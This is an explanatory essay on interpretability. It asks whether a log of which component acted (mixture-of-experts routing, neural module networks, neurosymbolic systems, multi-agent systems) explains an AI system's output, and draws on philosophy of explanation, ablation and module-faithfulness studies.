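# Does knowing which component acted explain what an AI system did?

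## What does it mean to know which component acted?

Many AI systems consist of separable parts, and software can log which part was active while the system worked on an input. A component is any part whose activity can be logged in this way. It may be a small neural network with a named job, a program that applies logical rules, one of several hundred parallel networks inside a language model, or a whole language model that works as one agent among several. In interpretability research, some researchers hold that such a log makes a system interpretable, meaning that a person can follow how it reached its output. Others have tested this idea and found it inadequate. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms people can understand.

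*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) prints part of one such log, for the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a component called the router sends each token to two of many parallel networks, called experts. In the first layer, the router sent "The" to expert 224 with a weight of 0.77 and to expert 4 with a weight of 0.23. It sent "film" to expert 136 with a weight of 0.95, and "December" to expert 240.

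Someone who reads only these numbers knows that expert 240 ran on "December", but not what expert 240 does. To find that out, the researchers had to look at the tokens most typical of each expert, which were names of months for expert 240 and words like "film" and "movie" for expert 136. Even with that list, the reader does not know what expert 240 computed from the word, or whether the model would have continued the sentence differently without that expert. In this model, one can at least trace why the router chose expert 240, because the router compares each token with a stored vector for each expert. With the usual kind of router, according to the paper, finding out why a token went to a particular expert takes further analysis.

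### Four kinds of system and their records

A neural module network answers questions about pictures or texts by chaining small networks together, each with a job that its designers named. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "All the dogs are black". The system turns the sentence into a short program in which *find* should locate the dogs, *filter* should keep the black ones, *count* should count each group, and *equal* should compare the two numbers. The record of a run contains the program and each module's output, which for *find* is a probability for every box an object detector drew on the image. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that runs every module at every step and averages the results using weights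 set by a controller, so which module acted is a matter of degree.

Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to explicit rules. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the network as learning from raw, noisy data and the symbolic part as reasoning over a predefined set of symbols. A typical record contains the symbols that the network produced and the rule-based steps that followed. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example in which a system that answers questions about pictures of simple solids gave the wrong answer "rubber". The intermediate symbols showed that the neural part had classified a green cylinder as rubber, so a developer could see that perception had gone wrong. The developer needed those symbols to find the error, because the neural part and the program both run every time, and knowing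 only that they ran would not have helped.

The log above came from a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model. These models leave the least detailed record of the four, listing only a few expert numbers and their weights for each token at each layer. Nobody assigned expert 240 a particular task. "Expert" is an engineering term and doesn't imply expertise in any subject.

In a multi-agent system, two or more language models work on one task, usually in distinct roles such as generating, refining or validating, according to *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026). The system's log can record the name of the agent acting at each step, the messages between agents and their calls to outside tools. In a related design, a router picks one whole model for each request, and the record may be only the model's name. In the interviews behind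 *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), one builder of multi-agent systems argued for audit logs and traces that would let developers and users follow the agents' communication step by step. Another wanted to see exactly what an agent was working on and in what context, because corruption could enter there.

Agents' messages are easier to read than expert numbers, but they can mislead. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a language model's fluent account of its reasons need not reflect the computation behind its output. A routing log avoids this problem because the software writes it from the computation itself. If the log lists expert 240, then expert 240 ran, though that is all the log guarantees.

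### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. In an ordinary "dense" model, each layer has one feed-forward network that computes part of this update for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with many parallel ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Developers use this design mainly because it lets a model have far more parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token.

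The router goes first. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix and so obtains one score $h_i(x)$ for each expert $i$. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores; call this set $T$. It then turns their scores into routing weights $g_i(x)$, the chosen experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$, each scaled by its weight:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{h_j(x)}},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

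*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, in which the weights of the chosen experts sum to one. The product $g_i(x)E_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s contribution.

Take four experts with $k=2$, and let the outputs have two coordinates where a real model has thousands. The numbers are invented.

| Expert | Score | Routing weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
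| 1 | 1.0 | not chosen | none | none |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.73 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.15, 0.07) |
| 3 | −0.5 | not chosen | none | none |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.27 | (−1.0, 2.0) | (−0.27, 0.54) |

The layer's update is the sum of the two contributions, (−0.12, 0.61). Expert 4 contributed nearly four times as much as expert 2, because its output was so much larger. But a log of this step would list expert 2 at 0.73 and expert 4 at 0.27, and most readers would take expert 2 for the main actor. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) does not use the routing weight as a measure of an expert's activity, because selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and its output may still be close to zero. The experts' shares also can't be recovered from the sum alone, because all the chosen experts write to the same coordinates.

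The weights also depend on the order of the router's steps. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a version in which the router computes weights over all the experts before it discards the low-scoring ones. In the example, this gives weights of 0.65 and 0.24, so a log would show different weights for the same scores.

The router chooses experts separately for every token at every MoE layer, and expert 17 in one layer is a different network from expert 17 in the next. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a model in which 92 of the 93 layers are MoE layers, each selecting 16 of 896 experts per token. That makes 92 × 16 = 1,472 selections per token, or about 736,000 for a 500-token answer, and a record that expert 17 handled a token covers only one of them. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 60 MoE layers that selects 8 of 256 experts, which makes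 480 selections per token. Both models also have shared experts that process every token, so the router's selections don't account for all of the computation.

According to *Motif 3* (2026), experts that a router happens to choose more often early in training receive more tokens and stronger gradients, so the router becomes even more likely to choose them and the others stay undertrained. Developers counter this with load balancing. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists two methods: adding a training penalty for uneven use, and adjusting a bias on each expert's selection score.

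Kimi K3 uses such a bias, which affects what a log entry means. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) reports that the router adds an expert-specific correction to each score before picking the top 16 experts, then computes the routing weights from the uncorrected scores. An expert can therefore be chosen over another with a higher uncorrected score. The log lists the chosen expert without showing that balancing affected the choice.

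To learn whether a component mattered, researchers can switch it off and see what changes, which is called ablation. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image classifier that robustly and uniquely detects dogs. With that neuron off, the classifier should get worse at classifying dogs. A log of activity can't replace this test, because it doesn't record what would have happened without the component. In the example above, setting expert 4's output to zero shrinks the update from (−0.12, 0.61) to (0.15, 0.07). Barring the router from choosing expert 4 is a different experiment, because expert 1 then takes the free place with a weight of 0.12 and expert 2's weight rises to 0.88. The result of an ablation therefore depends on how it is done, and Räuker and colleagues add that the effect of a change can also vary with the context and with whatever else the researchers have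 altered.

### The claim that modular systems are interpretable

The hope that people can understand a system part by part comes from software engineering. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) treated modular design as a way to make programs more flexible and easier to understand, and held that an engineer should be able to study the system one module at a time. Räuker and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks. They say modularity lets people understand a model "by analyzing its parts separately".

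In their survey *Mixture of Experts (MoE)*, Gan, Ning and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for mixtures of experts, that the router and its experts provide "a highly interpretable structure that can further enhance user trust". They argue that users can see where the router sent an input, and that the router's parameters show which features of the input weigh in the decision. They also argue that each expert's internal logic is often simpler than that of one large model, because the expert deals with a limited region of the data. The design does make routes traceable, but researchers dispute the empirical claims that a person would recognise an expert's region and that its logic is simple. Herbst and colleagues conclude from tests on existing models that MoEs are "inherently interpretable at the expert level", while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization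 in MoEs*, find that the patterns of specialisation resist human interpretation.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues, who advocate neurosymbolic systems, argue in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that such models are typically "interpretable by design" when the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols. The second condition matters more, and readers cannot tell from a log of active components whether a system meets it. In 2018, Hu and colleagues knew of no research that had evaluated in practice whether module networks were interpretable, although people sometimes called them that. Two years later, Subramanian and colleagues checked the modules' outputs and found that they often did not match the modules' names.

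Parnas also held that how well a modular design works depends on the criteria used to divide the system. In ordinary software, an engineer chooses the division and can read the code inside each part. In a module network, the designers choose the division and the names, but training determines what happens inside each module. In an MoE model, training also determines the division. It optimises for accurate text prediction and an even load across experts, and neither goal favours divisions that people would find natural. The engineering argument therefore gets weaker from software to module networks to MoE models, although all three are modular in that they have separate parts.

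An activity log is enough for some purposes, such as checking how a router distributes tokens among experts. *MixtureKit* (2025) presents a software toolkit that colours each token of a text by the expert that received it, and reports that this display helps identify idle experts and routers that send most tokens to one expert.

An overseer, a person who must decide whether to trust, correct or stop an AI system, usually needs to know more than which component acted. Räuker and colleagues list repairing faults and assigning responsibility among the reasons to look inside a model, and Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues for readable components on both grounds. In his example, a company uses an AI system to handle a customer's refund request and adds a checkpoint where a person can inspect the refund amount and change it before any money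 moves. With enough such checkpoints, Yang argues, "an undesired outcome traces to the step that bears it". He asks for much more than a component's name, since the value at the checkpoint must make sense to a person and changing it must change what follows.

Suppose this system is about to pay $900 when only $90 is due, and the log lists the component meant to calculate amounts as the one that acted. If that component does calculate amounts and made the error, the overseer can correct the figure and let the rest of the system run. But if an earlier component misread the request, or if training has left the listed component doing some other job, the same log entry would lead the overseer to repair the wrong part and leave the faulty one in service.

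## What must an explanation supply beyond the component's name?

Suppose a customer who bought ten lamps at $90 each wants to return one, and the refund system is about to pay $900. One component reads the customer's message and passes on the number of lamps, and another multiplies that number by the price. The reading component passes on 10 instead of 1, the calculating component arrives at $900, and the log shows that both ran. An overseer might want to know where the figure came from, how the system arrived at it, or why it was $900 and not $90. The overseer can tell from the log that the figure came from the calculating component. The system arrived at it by multiplying a price by a quantity. It was $900 and not $90 because the reading component misread the message.

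Philosophers of science have one account of what explains how something works and another of what explains why one result occurred rather than another. Under either account, a component's location alone is rarely a sufficient explanation.

### How a mechanism works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism, roughly, as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Explaining the phenomenon then means describing the parts, what each one does and how they fit together. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) presents the search for a mechanism as a flowchart. Researchers first characterise the phenomenon, then try to find where in the system the mechanism sits (localisation) and to split the phenomenon into simpler operations (decomposition). The flowchart has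 exits for cases where localisation or decomposition fails, because the parts responsible may be spread across the whole system. A component log provides a location immediately, but only among the parts the software records, and most of the work in the flowchart remains.

A name can also look like an explanation when it only restates what needs explaining. The encyclopedia's example is attributing a "hallucinogenic virtue" to a powder, which restates that the powder can cause hallucinations without explaining why. "The counting module counted the dogs" has the same problem if the only evidence that the module counts is its name.

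Carl Craver, another philosopher of mechanisms, proposed that a part can be shown to belong to a mechanism if it lies inside the system, changing its activity changes the system's behaviour, and changing the system's behaviour changes its activity. To test a counting module, a researcher would alter the module's output and see whether the answer changes. The researcher would also switch between questions that need counting and questions that don't, and see whether the module's activity changes. A log can help only with the second test. Critics object that a part and the whole containing it aren't separate enough for anyone to intervene on only one of them. Many conclude that Craver's criterion at best describes evidence that a part matters, and doesn't define what mattering is. The criterion is still useful to an overseer, who needs that evidence more than a definition.

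Philosophers also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Craver regards the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a mere "mechanism sketch". The model includes channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but it doesn't specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. Nobody in this dispute would accept a bare name as an explanation, and a full printout of an AI model's parameters wouldn't help an overseer either. The amount of detail an overseer needs depends on what they have to decide.

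### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, starts from why one result came out and not another. He argues that an explanation has to answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and that doing so is also sufficient. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

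$$E=\frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the charge per unit length, $r$ is the distance from the wire and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. The field is the same whether the wire is copper or iron, so the metal isn't part of the explanation.

Correlation doesn't pass this test. A barometer reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause or prevent one, because low air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an intervention, a change to the supposed cause that can affect the result only through that cause.

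An expert listed in a routing log may have run before the model's output changed without causing the change. For example, Expert 240 ran on "December", and the model may then have become more likely to continue with a year. But the word "December" could have caused both, and finding out requires an intervention such as ablating the expert.

Woodward limited his 1997 paper to general patterns and set aside single events, partly because of cases in which a second cause would have produced the same result anyway. He believed his account could cover them, though. An overseer usually asks about a single event, and AI systems can contain redundant components, so one component may produce an answer that the system would have given without it.

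### Transistors that only one game needed

In a thought experiment from *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those that no longer display video properly all have damaged video cards. Similar findings let her map which parts are necessary for which functions, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

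Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real version of this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, because engineers understand it completely. Their simulation covers all 3,510 of its main transistors and can run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They forced one transistor at a time to stay permanently on, though they describe this as removing it. They counted a game as broken if it never drew its first picture.

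Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and broke all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The counts add up to one more than the total of 3,510.) In a simple lesion study, a neuroscientist infers what a brain area does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. The same reasoning would imply that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors.

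Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specific to a game. Suppose *Pitfall* performs some operation before its first picture and the other two games do not. Removing a transistor needed for that operation would then break only *Pitfall*, although any other program that used the operation would need the transistor too. The experiment doesn't identify the operation, so it gives no basis for predicting the effect on a fourth game. In Woodward's terms, it answers only one what-if question, but an explanation should answer a range of them.

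Engineers can explain how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example by adding the contents of two small stores called registers. It then moves to the next instruction. Someone who knows this can work out what a new program will do.

Records of activity were also misleading. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching closely followed the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. Their paper shows five, and they knew that none of the five was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The list of months for expert 240 is similar evidence.

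When Jonas presented the study at a workshop, some of the audience told him that he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Jonas and Kording themselves note that neurons differ from transistors in being noisy, having far more inputs, and having evolved instead of being designed. *From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies on the grounds that their main contribution has been to separate mental functions from one another, and that many of the researchers cared little about exactly where the damage was.

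The choice of task also put the method at a disadvantage. Starting a game takes many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. I find this objection stronger than the complaint about brains because we can use it to design a better experiment.

Some of the differences matter less for AI, because researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network on their own computers, as they could with the simulated chip. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) claims that AI interpretability, including activation patching, repeats the neuroscientists' mistake of laying correlation maps over systems. That description fits activation patching badly, because it is an intervention. Researchers replace part of a model's internal state and watch the output. However, forcing a transistor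 on in the chip was also an intervention.

Size is a more important difference. A module, an expert or an agent is much larger than a transistor and could have a specific function. Jonas and Kording concede that disabling a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, though they would not call the result understanding. Their study therefore does not settle whether large components have distinct functions. It does show that a part can be necessary for a task without that task being its function.

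### When the name is enough

In some systems, naming the component that acted does explain the output. A decision list is a series of if-then rules that a program tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. Here is an invented list for loans:

1. If the applicant has an unpaid debt, refuse.
2. If the applicant earns at least $2,000 a month, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

A loan program refuses an applicant who earns $3,000 a month and has an unpaid debt, and it logs "rule 1". Anyone with the program's list of rules can see why, and can also work out what would have changed the result. Without the debt, the program would have gone on to rule 2 and approved the loan, while a higher income alone would have changed nothing. The reader needs the whole list, since "rule 3" means little to someone who doesn't know rules 1 and 2. Read with the list, the log entry explains what the program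 did, though it doesn't justify the bank's policy or confirm that the debt is real.

"Rule 1" works as an explanation because a person can look up the name and read a complete description, whereas looking up "Expert 240" yields large tables of numbers.

Identifying the component that caused an error may be enough to assign responsibility. Suppose the company bought the components of its refund system from different suppliers, and the contracts make each supplier liable for errors its component causes. The company then has to find the component that caused the overpayment, but it doesn't need to know how that component processes language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this use of the word "explain". It says that citing one salient factor that made the difference can be enough to explain an event by its history, as when people explain a case of lung cancer by smoking. The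 company still needs more than an activity log to find that factor, because both components ran and the one that produced the $900 did its arithmetic correctly.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be easy to follow and still be false. Philosophers of mechanisms distinguish descriptions of how a system could produce a result from descriptions of how it actually does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply a similar distinction to neural networks. A faithful explanation describes what happened inside the model, while a merely plausible one sounds right but may be entirely made up. They cite two research teams whose explanations of the same model each appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Whether people find an explanation satisfying is a separate question that requires experiments on people.

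A correct component log shows which component acted. The risk is that a reader who sees a name like "calculator" or "legal expert" will assume from the name what the component did.

European law requires explanations of some automated decisions to be faithful. In the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received suggested very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had classed her as not creditworthy.

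The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The judges added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result. This is close to Woodward's test, but the judges did not require every explanation to take this form.

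The judgment doesn't discuss component names, but a name alone would hardly meet its standard, because the person still wouldn't know which data the system used or how it used them. A full routing log would face the objection to listing every step. The standard is meant to let people contest decisions about themselves, whereas an engineer repairing the same system may well want the formula and all the steps.

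### Four tests for a component's name

An overseer can draw the conclusions a component's name suggests only if four conditions hold. Someone must have established what the component's job is. The component must have done that job on this particular input, since a part that usually works can still fail. Its output must have affected the result. And the overseer must know why the system chose this component rather than another. The table checks these conditions for three of the examples.

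| Test | Rule 1 in the loan list | The component that calculated $900 | Expert 240 on "December" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known job | Yes: anyone can read the rule | Yes, if someone has checked that it multiplies | Partly: it tends to receive months |
| Job done on this input | Yes: the applicant had a debt | Yes: 10 × $90 = $900 | Unknown |
| Difference to the result | Yes: without the rule, the program would have approved the loan | Yes: another figure would have changed the payment | Unknown without an intervention |
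| Known reason for selection | Yes: it was the first rule that applied | Yes: every refund goes through it | Yes: the token matched its stored vector |

A component can pass some of the tests and fail others. The lesion experiment showed that each of the 186 transistors made a difference to one game, but nobody could have named a transistor's job from that result. A redundant component may do a known job correctly and make no difference. A component can also pass all four tests without being the source of an error. The calculating component passes them all, and the overseer finds the fault only by applying the tests to the reading component, which has a known job and failed to do it on this message.

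These tests are a way to sort evidence and are less demanding than a theory of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the causal workings of neural networks. The explanation must concern the network itself rather than the wider system around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. A routing log meets the second condition, because an expert certainly exists inside the network. The causal chain is harder to supply, and the tests about the job done, the difference made and the reason for selection each cover part of it. Multi-agent systems fall largely outside Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because much of their activity happens between models, whereas the four tests apply to any component.

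Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss explanations that sort a model's inputs into groups and use each group to predict the model's behaviour. They accept that such groupings simplify and can be tested, but reject them as causal explanations. A list of the tokens an expert receives is much like one of these groupings, so it bears on only the first of the four tests.

To choose between rival valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use what they call explanatory virtues, and two of these help in judging claims about a component's job. A fruitful explanation predicts data that the researchers hadn't seen when they proposed it. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score

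$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Suppose researchers label expert 240 "months" and then find that it also runs on "Friday". They could change the label to "dates", and after the next surprise to "words about time". Each new label fits the tokens seen so far, but a label that researchers can stretch this easily gives an overseer little reason to expect that it will hold for the next input.

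## Do modules that are given a job carry it out?

Someone proposed a job for Expert 240 only after looking at its tokens. In a neural module network, the designers name each module before training, so a name such as *find* is a prediction about the module's output. Researchers can check that prediction by comparing the output with the picture.

### A readable program

Written out in full, the program for "All the dogs are black" is:

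`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

If the picture contains a black dog and a white dog, the two counts should be 2 and 1, and the answer is False. The plan is easy to follow, but developers usually train such a network only on correct final answers. Training adjusts all the modules together to bring the network's answer closer to the correct one, so the modules can divide the work in any way that produces the right answer.

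Subramanian and colleagues give an example with two dogs, one of them not black. Their basic network correctly answered False, but its *find* module missed one of the dogs because it was also doing *filter*'s job, in effect looking for black dogs. If the later modules had done only their own jobs, the counts of dogs and of black dogs would both have been 1, and the answer would have been True. Presumably a later module made up for the missing dog. Someone who saw only the program and the correct answer would have had no reason to suspect this.

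Before 2020, researchers mostly judged modules by looking at a few examples, although Hu and colleagues asked people in 2018 to rate how clear the reasoning was. Subramanian and colleagues measured what they call module-wise faithfulness, which is how often each module's output matched what a person would expect from its name. They supplied correct programs, so a low score could not come from translating a sentence into the wrong program.

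For pictures, they used a dataset in which the network must decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. Annotators took 536 examples and drew the boxes that each module should have picked out. A box chosen by a module counted as correct if it overlapped a hand-drawn box closely enough: the area the two boxes shared had to be more than half of the area they covered together. Precision $P$ is the share of the module's chosen boxes that were correct, and recall $R$ is the share of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. The score for each example combines them:

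$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If *find* marks only the black dog, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.67. The modules can choose only among boxes that a separate object detector proposes, and the detector misses some objects, so even perfect modules would average 0.89.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | none to measure |
| Flexible *count* | 71.2 | 0.11 |
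| *Count* that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| *Count* with few parameters | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with sentence context removed | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with practice for *find* and *filter* | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was also the least faithful, with a faithfulness score of 0.11. A developer choosing by accuracy, as developers normally do, would have picked it. Its precision and recall each averaged 0.39, but the score that combines them was much lower because they were seldom both high on the same example.

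### How one module takes over another's work

Every program in this dataset needs *count*, and its design affected the modules that supply its input. The flexible version receives the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities that *find* or *filter* assigned to them. It has enough parameters to pick out the objects itself, so the final answer can be right whatever the earlier modules do. Training therefore does little to correct them. In one case, *find* produced meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, and *count* still returned the correct number, three.

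The simplest version of *count* adds up the probabilities. If *find* gives two dogs a probability of 0.9 each, the count is 1.8. The total is right only if *find* marks the right boxes, so training on errors in the total pushes *find* towards its intended job. But this module counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 0.05 each add a nonexistent object to the total. Subramanian and colleagues therefore also tried a version with fewer than 300 parameters that learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes but has no access to the picture. It recovered some of the lost accuracy at the same level of faithfulness.

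One module can also do another's job because of how words are encoded. Modern language networks encode each word together with its sentence, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may contain the information that the car is red. A *find* module that receives only "car" can then learn to find red cars, which leaves *filter* with nothing to do. In a picture of llamas, *find[llamas]* marked none of them, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama in the picture was eating. When the researchers blanked out the other words before encoding, the module selected the llamas. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) describes the same risk for "red objects left of the cube". A module named for the spatial relation may learn to select things that are both to the left and red, which makes its name misleading.

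The other remedy was to train *find* and *filter* before the main training, using simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and labels showing which boxes were correct. Together with the removal of context, this raised faithfulness to 0.47, but accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than the flexible network's.

That is still only about half of the possible score, and not every module improved. *Find* rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while *relocate*, which often has to locate small objects, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. The same module can also work on one input and fail on another. *Find* averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.05 for safety pins.

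A low score doesn't always mean that a module has taken on a different job, though. A *find* module that can't recognise a safety pin is failing at the right job, and a score can also be low because people have trouble drawing a box around water or grass. The measure doesn't separate these cases from those where a module has taken over *filter*'s work. This matters for repair because more pictures of safety pins would help a module that can't recognise them, but might do nothing for one that is doing another module's job.

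For text, Subramanian and colleagues used questions about passages, some of which require comparing or adding numbers. They marked the words that each module should select in 215 questions. A module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and its score is

$$I=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\sum_{j\in s_i}p_j\Big)$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the correct stretches of text and $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$. Lower is better. With one correct stretch, a module that puts half its probability there scores 0.69, and a module that puts 1% there scores 4.6.

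A network trained with some correct programs had a faithfulness score of 11.2, where lower is better. When the researchers also gave it labels for the outputs of some modules, the score improved to 6.5, and the quality of its answers went from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100. Another network contained a module that answered directly from the passage, without any of the named steps. Removing that module improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8.

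One of their text results is hard to interpret. They removed the modules for sorting and comparing, so *find* had to pick out the longest touchdown by itself, and they report that faithfulness deteriorated to 8.4. That is worse than the 6.5 of the network with module labels but better than the 11.2 of the network without labels.

Some module networks do better. Berlot-Attwell reviews one that outlines objects in pictures. Its researchers could see what each step had selected by passing any module's output to the final drawing module. Most modules did what their names suggested, but one had become a preprocessing step. Designers can also write a module's operation by hand, for example by having *and* take the smaller of two probabilities, so that the module has nothing to learn. Berlot-Attwell points out that this makes a system easier to trace and harder to extend. The learned symbols that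 the fixed operations work on may still not mean what their names suggest.

### Whether faithful modules cope better with new questions

Designers hoped to reuse modules in new combinations. If *filter* filters, it should work in a program that was not in the training data, while a *find* module that also does *filter*'s job should cause errors there. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on pictures in three ways. They trained networks on programs of up to seven modules and tested them on longer ones. They trained on programs with at most one *filter* and tested on programs with two or more. They also trained on programs that never contained both *filter* and *with-relation* and tested on programs that did. The more faithful networks did not do better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

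The text experiment had the opposite result. The training questions asked for maximums and "greater than", and the test questions asked for minimums and "less than". The network scored 78.3 on the test questions when it was trained with labels for module outputs, and 32.3 when it was trained without them. But the labels also taught the network where the relevant numbers and dates were, so the experiment can't show that faithfulness itself produced the gain.

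Another test used questions about simple solids in combinations absent from training. According to Berlot-Attwell, one type of module network failed on them even when researchers supplied the correct programs, which suggests that its modules did not work as intended once rearranged. A redesigned network answered all but one family of questions almost perfectly. The two designs differed in several ways, so it is unclear which change helped. This evidence suggests that good performance on new questions is a poor substitute for checking the modules' outputs.

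### Tasks with a known division of labour

With real pictures, one could object that the network may have found its own sensible division of labour, and that only the names are wrong. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by building tasks from known rules. In their simplest task, the network receives two numbers and a signal $c$ that indicates which rule applies, and it must compute

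$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

One rule might be $2x_1+x_2$ and another $x_1-3x_2$. The network had as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32, so ideally each module would handle one rule. The researchers trained about 20,000 models and used fresh data at every step, so a shortage of examples can't explain any failure.

They measured two faults. Collapse means that some modules stay idle while others cover several rules. One of their measures is

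$$C_W=1-R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of the total activity. With four modules, the measure is 0 if each does a quarter of the work, 0.6 if the least used does a tenth, and 1 if some module never acts. Poor specialisation means that every module contributes to every rule. To measure it, the researchers made a table with a row for each rule and a column for each module, and calculated how far it was from a table with a single 1 in each row and column.

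A network that activates its modules at random avoids collapse, but its modules specialise very poorly. So the even load that developers of MoE models aim for isn't evidence that the experts have separate jobs.

Networks usually performed best when the researchers had fixed the correct module for each rule. Networks that had to learn the assignment beat a single undivided network, but often only slightly. Both faults got worse as the number of rules rose, and they persisted even when the choice of module could depend only on the signal $c$. These networks could have represented the perfect division, but training didn't produce it. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings or try load balancing, so better methods might have narrowed the gap. Their measures also track which module is active for which rule, so a module could score well on them and still compute the rule badly.

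Dividing a network into loosely connected parts doesn't guarantee that the parts will do different jobs either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that a network with moderately high structural separation can have almost no separation of function. The parts reliably specialized only when the connections between them were very sparse.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, offer a mathematical explanation. In a small version of their set-up, objects are large or small, square or round, and red or blue, which makes eight objects. Each object also has an identifying label of its own. Suppose the network must report the colour. It can read the colour directly, or it can use the label, since anyone who knows which object it is also knows its colour. Both routes give the right answer in training,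 and gradient descent, the usual training method, uses a mixture of them. For the linear networks that the theory covers, the equations imply that the share of the answer that comes from the features is

$$\frac{2^{n}}{2^{n}+k r^{2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of two-valued features, $k$ is the number of copies of the label in the input, and $r$ is the label's strength. With three features and one label of strength 1, the network takes 8/9 of its answer from the features and 1/9 from the label. With eight copies of the label, it takes half from each.

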